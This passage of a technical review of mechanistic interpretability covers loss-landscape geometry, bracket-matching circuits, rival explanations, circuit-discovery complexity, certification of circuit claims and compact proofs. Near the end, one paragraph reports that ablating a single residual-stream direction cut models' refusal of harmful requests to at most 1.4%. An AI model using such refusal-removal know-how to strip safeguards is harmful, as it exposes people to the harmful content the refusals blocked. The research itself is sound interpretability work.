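The result also depends on the noise. The universal machine compares the current state with every row of the table and draws a new reading for each comparison, so one misreading spoils only one comparison. If a misreading spoiled the whole step instead, the second program would move off the A without accepting and would fail on A, AB and AA as well. Its H would be 4w²/6, so the curvature would be four times as large, but λ would still be 1/2.

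### How equal outputs can have different geometry

A program that corrects its own errors has a lower λ. Suppose one program reads an entry once, and another reads it three times and takes the majority. Without misreadings, they give the same output. If each reading is wrong with probability w, the first program fails with probability w, so H = w² and λ = 1/2. The second fails only if at least two readings are wrong, which has probability about 3w², so H ≈ 9w⁴ and λ = 1/4. With 10,000 examples, this difference in λ would lead a Bayesian learner to favour the second program by a factor of about 10,000^(1/4) = 10, other terms being equal.

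Murfet and Troiani prove a general bound. If a program still gives the right answers after any C misreadings from a set of d possible kinds, then λ for that set is at most

d / (2(C + 1)).

With d = 1 and C = 1 this is 1/4, as in the example. The program that looks for an A has 30 possible kinds of misreading, and 24 of them are harmless on their own for the six strings. The λ for these 24 is therefore at most 6, whereas a regular model with 24 parameters would have 12. Two misreadings that are harmless on their own can still be harmful together. For example, on the string A, the program might write a B over the A and then misread what to do on a B in the state "accept".

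The bound assumes that the machine reads the rest of the table correctly. A real voting scheme needs extra entries to count the votes, and these can fail too, so the bound does not show that adding a voting scheme lowers λ for the whole program.

The geometry also reflects how a program divides its work. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of kind i makes the answer to x wrong. Then

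½ × ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = average over x of gᵢ(x) × gⱼ(x).

If a program handles two classes of input in separate branches, misreading an instruction in one branch cannot affect inputs that go to the other, so this average is zero for any pair of instructions with one from each branch. With only the matrix of second derivatives, a researcher could infer which instructions matter for the same inputs, but not what those instructions do.

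### Two rules for matching parentheses

Neural networks allow a similar comparison when two algorithms fit the same training data. Wang and Murfet used a task from Li and colleagues in which a small transformer decides whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested, as (()) is and ))(( is not. The training data exclude every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is wrongly nested. A network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the number of opening and closing parentheses. Its answers to the excluded sequences show which rule it learned.

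Both rules reach zero training loss, so a Bayesian learner with enough data should favour whichever solution has the lower λ. Changing the data can change λ. Wang and Murfet looked for training sequences that would change it more for one solution than for the other, using susceptibilities, which predict how a small change in the data affects a chosen quantity. To favour nesting, they derived that each sequence should gain weight roughly in proportion to

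susceptibility at the counting solution − susceptibility at the nesting solution.

In 30 trained models, these susceptibilities stood out for two kinds of sequence. "Almost nested" sequences, such as (()))), would be correct without the last two parentheses. "Almost equal" sequences have two parentheses too many of one type, and at most points in them the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones. Both rules reject both kinds, so adding more of them gives the network no evidence about which rule is right.

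Wang and Murfet added sequences of each kind to the data, estimated the LLC of 15 existing models on each dataset, and trained 100 new models on each.

| Training data | Change in estimated LLC | Average accuracy on the left-out sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 31.0% |
| More almost nested | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.4% |
| More almost equal | Fell for both, but more for nesting | 49.7% |

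All 100 new models trained with more almost nested sequences learned to count. The almost equal sequences shifted the models towards nesting, as intended. Wang and Murfet had expected these sequences to do this by raising the LLC of the counting solution, but the sequences lowered the LLC of the nesting solution instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the prediction, which holds only for small changes.

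The same change in the data affected the LLC of the two kinds of model differently, which is good evidence that geometry can distinguish mechanisms with the same training behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the LLC determined which rule the new models learned, because extra sequences can influence training in other ways. Wang and Murfet also say that ordinary training may not find the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour; that it does is still a hypothesis. They also needed examples of both kinds of model to calculate which data to add.

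### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues carried out the other test, checking whether the components that matter under intervention are also the ones that the data constrain. They studied Pythia-1B, a language model with 16 layers, each containing eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. The model reads a nested sequence of four types of bracket and has to predict the next closing bracket. A standard algorithm for this task keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open. It puts each new opening bracket on top, and the next closing bracket has to match the one on top.

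Pythia-1B has only partly learned the task. Its top prediction is the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal at that point. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one highest 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 components using interventions and other standard tools, without any information about the geometry. It has five stages:

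1. The eight heads and the MLP of the first layer encode the current bracket.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in the next five layers update the stack.
3. Five heads from the eighth layer onwards read the type of the bracket on top.
4. The MLP in the twelfth layer helps turn that type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

The evidence for the second stage is strong. Ji and colleagues found 24 activation directions that represent the stack's contents. Removing these directions from the second-stage components' outputs lowered accuracy on new sequences from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58% and 63%. But the account is incomplete. When they reduced the outputs of 24 components to the variables they had identified, the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one fell to 76% of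 its original strength.

### Why the standard sampler fails

Ji and colleagues measure a component's geometry by changing its weights and recording how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. Langevin sampling is the usual way to choose the changes, but its noise moves the weights of Pythia-1B too far. With a step size of 0.00001, 160 steps of noise move a weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04, which is roughly three times the size of a typical weight in the model.

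None of the 48 sampling runs with this step size and standard settings ended in the region where the predictions stay nearly the same. Most of the LLC estimates were negative, because the sampler also follows the gradient of the loss and had in effect trained the model on the test sequences. Keeping the weights within about 5% of their typical size would require a pull towards the trained values about 7,000 times as strong as the standard one, which would outweigh the loss.

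Ji and colleagues instead made much smaller random changes to single components. At 2.5% of a typical weight, almost all of these changes stayed inside that region. The problem with the sampler need not affect the three-million-parameter models of earlier studies, because it depends on the size of the noise relative to the weights.

### Summing curvature or counting directions

Inside this region the loss is close to a quadratic function, so its curvature nearly determines the LLC estimate. If μᵢ is the curvature in direction i, the estimate for a quadratic loss is

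½ × sum over i of sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ),

where s is larger when the sampling distribution favours low loss more strongly or lets the weights move further. For small s, the estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, known as the Fisher trace. For large s, every direction with enough curvature contributes about 1/2, so the estimate counts constrained directions.

The two can rank components differently. Suppose component X has one direction with curvature 1,000, and component Y has ten directions, each with curvature 10. At s = 0.0001, the estimate is 0.045 for X and 0.005 for Y. At s = 10, it is 0.50 for X and 4.95 for Y.

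Ji and colleagues found that the count did not level off as s increased. Between s = 10,000 and s = 1,000,000 it grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in s, because the curvatures form a continuous range from large to tiny. If a component had some clearly constrained directions and others that were completely free, the count would reach a plateau from which λ could be read. Without a plateau, an estimate for a component of Pythia-1B is meaningful only together with the s they used.

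### Geometry against causal effect

At the end of training, the LLC estimates ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation). But these estimates used a small s, and their ranking matched the ranking by Fisher trace almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997, so the agreement is between ablation and ordinary curvature.

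The match also depends on choices that have little to do with the mechanism. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16, although Ji and colleagues tested just 177 positions there and had not identified the circuit on such text. In these measurements, each weight could vary in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When they let all weights vary by the same absolute amount instead, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial sequences and 0.56 on natural text.

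Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, so Ji and colleagues could also test whether geometry and causal effect change at the same time. They correlated changes in the two between neighbouring checkpoints, controlling for changes in the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The table gives the median correlation for three measures.

| Measure | With the component's own ablation effect | With the typical ablation effect in the model | Own effect, circuit components only |
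|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The Fisher trace correlated positively with a component's own ablation effect for 97% of components, so the relationship is real. But the correlation is nearly as strong if we replace each component's ablation effect with the median over all components. Most of it therefore reflects a trend shared across the model, and a rise in a head's Fisher trace is poor evidence that that particular head has become more important.

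A component's curvature depends on the rest of the network. In a sample of 33 components, Ji and colleagues attributed only 21% of the changes in Fisher trace to the component's own weights. They attributed 35% to changes in earlier layers and 44% to changes elsewhere, mostly in later layers.

Of the three measures, the count of constrained directions is the closest to λ, and it is more specific to each component. But it barely varies with the causal effect of the circuit's components, whose mechanism is known. Ji and colleagues explain that these components gain influence by acting more strongly in directions that are already constrained, which raises the sum of the curvatures but not the count.

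The third measure does much better, but it is not independent evidence. It records how much the predictions change when a component's output becomes slightly larger or smaller, and ablation reduces the same output to zero.

### What remains beyond curvature

Researchers used Fisher information to measure the importance of weights long before anyone estimated LLCs for neural networks. Singular learning theory adds something here only if the loss contains information that curvature misses. To find out, Ji and colleagues wrote the average rise in loss after random changes of size r as

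r²A + r⁴B + smaller terms,

where A is half the sum of the curvatures and B measures the first departure from a quadratic shape.

For changes of 2.5% of a typical weight, the quadratic term alone was accurate to within 0.04%. The discrepancy was 0.65% for changes of 10% and reached about 10% only for changes of 40%, many of which altered the predictions too much. B was also a poor indicator of a component's role. After Ji and colleagues controlled for A, the loss, the size of the weights and the training step, a component's causal effect tended to be slightly smaller at checkpoints where its B was higher. Across the same checkpoints, however, B correlated with the component's estimates from the Langevin sampler at 0.50. The sampler moves the weights far enough to leave the quadratic region, so its estimates partly reflect a departure from curvature that is a poor indicator of what a component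 does.

Ji and colleagues found a small positive result for pairs of components. They measured how scaling one component's output changes the model's response to scaling another's. Across 43 pairs from the circuit, this measure correlated with the part of the joint ablation effect that single ablations could not account for, even after they controlled for curvature. The correlation was only 0.14 to 0.16, but it held in three new batches of sequences and was 0.05 for comparable pairs chosen without regard to the circuit.

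### Redundant heads

Loss geometry could in principle reveal backups. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output a + b − ab, with both weights at 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0, so each weight is a backup for the other. Varying one weight alone doesn't change the output, so that weight's λ is 0. If both vary, with a = 1 + u and b = 1 + v, the output is 1 − uv. The squared error is then u²v², and λ is 1/2. Measuring the weights together therefore reveals a constraint that doesn't appear when each is measured alone.

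At step 32,000, partway through training, the eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B were redundant in this way. Ablating all eight together lowered the model's preference for the correct closing bracket by 2.80 logits. Ablating them one at a time changed it by only 0.46 in total, even if we count every change as harm. A researcher could not have detected this redundancy by comparing the LLC estimate for the whole group, 1.80, with the sum of the separate estimates, 1.84.

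This is because the estimates describe small changes around the trained weights, where the loss is almost quadratic. For a quadratic loss, the joint estimate can never exceed the sum of the separate ones. Backups become visible when a component is removed entirely, which is a large change.

### Tightly constrained by what

Even an exact value of λ would not measure how much a component matters. Suppose a model predicts a number with noise of variance 1, and its prediction is s × θ, where s is fixed and training has set θ to 1. The divergence K is ½s²(θ − 1)², so λ is 1/2 for any nonzero s. Setting θ to zero raises K from 0 to s²/2, which is 0.005 if s is 0.1 and 50 if s is 10. Ablation therefore has an effect 10,000 times as large in the second case, although the data constrain one direction in both.

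λ also does not show what kind of freedom the weights have. Wang and Murfet had to test their models on sequences like ))(( to tell which ones counted brackets, and Ji and colleagues had to remove directions from certain components' outputs to learn that those components keep track of open brackets. λ measures how tightly the data constrain a solution, and a change in it can suggest when and where to look for a new mechanism, but it does not identify the algorithm.

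## What can be established when the explanation is not unique

If several explanations of a network pass the same tests, a researcher can accept any of them that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. The researcher can also make the tests stricter until only one explanation passes, or treat the explanations that fit equally well as one class and ask what is true of all of them.

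### Whether rival explanations are a problem

Méloux and colleagues point out that explanations often coexist because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. They call two explanations incompatible only if they share a goal and simplify in the same way, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. They attribute part of the wish for a single explanation to a psychological preference for one coherent account and a definite conclusion.

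On a pragmatic view, even incompatible explanations are acceptable if they are useful. Méloux and colleagues cite the dispute over directions that activate a dormant pathway, in which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that such directions still predict and control the model's output. In the three-unit example of Makelov and colleagues, patching along the misleading direction does change the output, so someone who only wants to steer the network can rely on it. But someone who concluded that the first two units carry the signal would wrongly expect the output to change if both were set to zero.

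The pragmatic view therefore works if researchers state the intended use of an explanation in advance and test whether the explanation serves it. An audit is a harder case because it is partly meant to anticipate situations that nobody has listed.

### When rivals make the same predictions

Méloux and colleagues compare the problem to classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian form. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at a distance x from its rest position and moving at speed v, the Lagrangian form starts from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, ½mv² − ½kx². The mass follows the path for which the total of this quantity over time stays the same, to first order, when the path is changed slightly. The Hamiltonian form starts from the sum of the two energies, p²/2m + ½kx², where p is the momentum. In this form, the position changes at the rate p/m and the momentum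 at the rate −kx.

Both forms give an acceleration of −kx/m. With k = 20, m = 2 and x = 0.1, that is −1 metre per second squared. The two forms describe the world in different terms, but they predict the same result for every measurement, so no experiment can distinguish between them. Philosophers call this contrastive underdetermination.

Two logically equivalent formulas for XOR give the same output on every input, so no input-output test can distinguish them. Most rival explanations of networks agree only on the tests that someone has run. Checking that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match gives the same answers in training as checking that they nest correctly, but the two methods give different answers to ))((. Networks that use the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition agree on every sum until someone prunes them to a single circular embedding. A circuit without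 backup heads predicts the intact model's answers as well as one that includes them, but their predictions differ when someone deletes the name mover heads, which the backups partly replace.

In these cases, a new input or an edit to the network distinguishes between the explanations, so they are different hypotheses rather than two wordings of the same one. Researchers can set any activation in an artificial network to any value, which gives them far more freedom to experiment than a neuroscientist has. The difficulty is finding an experiment that tells the explanations apart and having the resources to run it.

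### What stricter criteria would require

Méloux and colleagues suggest adopting stricter criteria from causal abstraction. Interchange interventions test only the neurons that an explanation mentions, whereas full causal abstraction requires an account of all the network's states and a causal reason for leaving any component out. An explanation that assigned logic gates to four of the six hidden neurons in an XOR network would also have to show why the other two do not matter. They also favour testing an explanation against several independent criteria, as neuroscientists do. They doubt that uniqueness is always achievable, because it may depend on assumptions that real networks do not meet.

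Finding a circuit that meets stricter criteria can also take too much computation. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that, for multi-layer perceptrons, it is NP-complete to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one given input. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

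The problem is even harder if the circuit must agree with the network on all inputs, because just checking a proposed circuit may require trying every input. A network with 100 binary input units has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset fail outside it.

Other results bear directly on uniqueness and redundancy:

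- Counting the circuits that reproduce a behaviour is also intractable in general, so a researcher usually cannot find out how many rivals an explanation has.
- Finding a small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Such a set would be valuable because ablating it would leave no intact backup route.
- Checking that no combination of up to k neurons from a chosen group changes the output when removed is hard in general but feasible if the group is small. A group of 40 neurons already has about a trillion subsets.

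Finding small circuits is hard even in shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee finding a circuit that exceeds the smallest one by at most a fixed number of neurons.

Some weaker goals are easy, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit. Adolfi and colleagues define this as a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and gives a different answer when all of them are removed. If we remove them one by one in a fixed order, the answer must change at some step, and we can find such a step in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range. The neurons remaining just before that step form a quasi-minimal circuit, although many of them may be superfluous.

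Adolfi and colleagues say that ACDC, the algorithm that produced Makou and colleagues' circuits, is well suited to finding circuits of this kind but unlikely to find minimal ones. This would help explain why ACDC's results vary with its settings. However, the proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this but think the evidence so far is against it. They also note that some of the hard problems can be translated into a standard logic problem that has good practical solvers.

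### Comparing networks without naming their algorithm

It may be easier to show that two networks work in the same way than to say what that way is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all these networks, so they generate a sample. They take a trained network and alter or ablate components outside its circuit for the task. This should leave the mechanism intact, so each altered copy counts as another implementation. The comparison has four steps:

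1. Make two variants of network 1 and two of network 2.
2. Run the variants on the same inputs and measure how well a linear map can turn one variant's activations into another's.
3. Score a point if a variant of network 1 is at least as similar to its sibling as to a variant of network 2. Do the same for network 2.
4. Repeat this n times and compute

congruity = 1 − |points/n − 1|.

If the networks share an interpretation, a variant should be closer to its sibling only about half the time. Each round then gives about one point, so congruity is close to 1. If the interpretations differ, the sibling should nearly always be closer, which gives about two points per round and a congruity near 0. Over 100 rounds, 105 points give a congruity of 0.95 and 190 points give 0.10.

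Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose algorithms they had written by hand. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers first, and two count them to detect duplicates. With 100 variants of each algorithm, congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm and low between variants of different ones. It also reflected how closely two algorithms were related, averaging 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

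Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the Mary and John task, for which earlier studies had found a different circuit in each family. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva do not know why. If the method is reliable, a researcher could study Pythia-160M and apply the interpretation to Pythia-2.8B.

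The method does not require naming the algorithm, but its application to the language models relied on circuits that other researchers had found. If those circuits omit backup heads, changing the "unimportant" components could change the mechanism. The score can also mislead when one network's variants differ much more than the other's. Suppose network 1's variants are nearly identical, while network 2's variants are all closer to network 1 than to each other. Network 1 then gets a point in every round and network 2 gets none, so congruity is 1 even though the two sets clearly differ. Sun and Toneva's theoretical guarantee also weakens when implementations of the same interpretation vary widely.

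Whether networks are equivalent also depends on how detailed the interpretation is. All accurate networks are equivalent if the interpretation is only "gives the right answer", but a network is equivalent only to itself if the interpretation specifies the entire computation. Treating equivalent explanations as one class therefore lets researchers ignore differences that don't matter, but they still have to decide which differences matter.

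### What a finite experiment can certify

A researcher can also establish a narrower claim without settling the full explanation. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines when experiments can establish such a claim and how many interventions they need. The researcher wants a rule that asserts a false claim with probability at most α, whatever the true mechanism is.

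The answer depends on the mechanisms that would make the claim false. For each of them, we can calculate how much evidence an average intervention provides against it when the true mechanism is at work. Let D* be this amount for the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, with the interventions divided among the available experiments in the best way. If D* is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. Otherwise, a rule that is sure to certify it needs, on average, at least

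log(1/α) / D*

interventions, where the logarithm is natural.

He and colleagues give an example in which D* is zero because the researcher cannot observe enough. In a network of noisy binary units, two units are hidden, and the recordings depend on them only through the product of two numbers that describe their reliability. The recordings therefore cannot determine each number separately, just as observing x and y in the network y = a × b × x reveals only the product of a and b. Longer recordings of the other units do not resolve this ambiguity, but a single intervention on a hidden unit does.

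For a case with a positive D*, He and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to report whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. The claim was that some set of at most three hidden units carries this information. To test a set, they patched in its activations from another sequence and checked whether the network answered as if it had read that one. The set had to succeed more than 90% of the time, and the best one succeeded 94% of the time. Then

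D* = 0.94 × log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102.

With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.00, so the minimum is about 293 interventions. The method of He and colleagues used a median of about 1,280, partly because it started without information about which of the 42 possible sets would succeed. When the best set's rate was 92%, the minimum rose to about 1,260 and the method used about 5,800. Halving the distance between the best set's rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed.

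Researchers usually measure many circuits on a fixed batch of prompts and report the best. The best estimate tends to be too high, because a circuit is more likely to come first when chance raises its score. In He and colleagues' tests on language models, this practice accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Their own method accepted no false claims in 3,600 trials.

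### Two heads or three

He and colleagues applied the same kind of test to the Mary and John task. They changed which name the sentence repeats, which changes the right answer. They then ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced a few heads' outputs at the last token with those from the changed sentence. A set of heads succeeds if the model then prefers the other name. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a chosen threshold.

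At a 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needs three heads. The best single head succeeds 7% of the time, the best pair 47% and the best three 90.5%. These three heads steer attention away from the repeated name and are not name movers. Five other models share the same architecture and differ from one another only in random seed. Each needs two heads, and exactly one pair passes in each model. All six models are 98.9–99.8% accurate on the task itself.

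OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately from the other five models, so its extra head may not be due to the seed. The 95% threshold gives better evidence that the seed matters, because three of those five models then need two heads and the other two need three. Circuit size also depends heavily on the threshold. GPT-2 small's three heads pass the 90% threshold by only half a percentage point, so it would need a fourth at 91%. At the 95% threshold, one of the five models went from two heads to three and back in the second half of its training, while its accuracy hardly changed.

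In each of the five models, the pair is unique only in being the smallest set that can switch the answer when patched at the last token. It does not fully explain how the model finds the name. Wang and colleagues' circuit for GPT-2 small, for example, also includes heads that act earlier in the sentence.

### Claims with a price set in advance

He and colleagues also audited seven larger models, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, on three tasks: Mary and John, naming a country's capital, and multiple choice. Before each audit, they registered the claim and a predicted range for the number of interventions needed to certify it. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. The three failures were all in the smallest model at a threshold of 98%, where the best sets succeeded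 98.0–98.1% of the time, too close to the threshold to certify with the number of interventions allowed.

Each of these claims was that patching some set of at most k heads at the last token switches the model's answer more often than a given threshold on one kind of prompt. He and colleagues registered a claim only if a pilot study suggested it was true. The 220 successes therefore show that the method can confirm claims of this form with a predictable amount of work, but not that 99% of claims about circuits are true.

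Showing that some set of heads of a given size works requires only one successful set, so non-uniqueness is not an obstacle. Showing that no smaller set works takes more tests because every smaller set has to fail. Ruling out all pairs of heads took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions per model. He and colleagues could determine the exact minimum circuit size at the 90% threshold in 6 of 16 combinations of model and task. For naming capitals, the minimum was two heads in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters but three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion.

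They also tested the claim that there is a single direction in the residual stream whose removal stops a model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. In the five models that refuse most such requests, 120 to 200 interventions were enough to certify the claim. Removing the direction cut refusals from 65–91% of the requests to at most 1.4%. (A reply counted as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a typical refusal phrase.) He and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on one direction, but the certified claim does not rule out other directions whose removal would have the same effect.

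### Proofs that use an explanation

These certificates allow a small probability of error and apply to prompts like those in the test. A mathematical proof can give a guarantee without sampling error. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The transformers had one attention layer and no MLPs, and their task was to output the largest of K numbers.

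The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every input. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. If the proposed explanation is that the network attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it, a proof could check how much more strongly the network attends to the larger number in each of the 64² = 4,096 ordered pairs, and then bound the effect of everything else. This takes much less computation but may prove a lower accuracy than the network has.

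Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes shorter proofs possible. They also found that the tightness of the proven bound can measure an explanation's faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together, and cites later uses of it by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is related work on finding circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

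A proof that bounds a network's accuracy does not require a unique explanation. If two explanations lead to valid proofs, both bounds are true, and a researcher can prefer the explanation that gives the tighter bound or the shorter proof. The bound from a valid proof is true even if the explanation behind it is wrong, but it will then usually be too weak to be useful. The guarantee covers only the network's accuracy on the specified inputs, not its behaviour after an edit.

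The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is the small errors that an explanation doesn't account for. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all add up. If 100 such errors can each change a score by 0.01, the proof must allow for a total change of 1, even though independent errors with random signs would typically add up to about 0.1. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead, which would give up the certainty of a proof.
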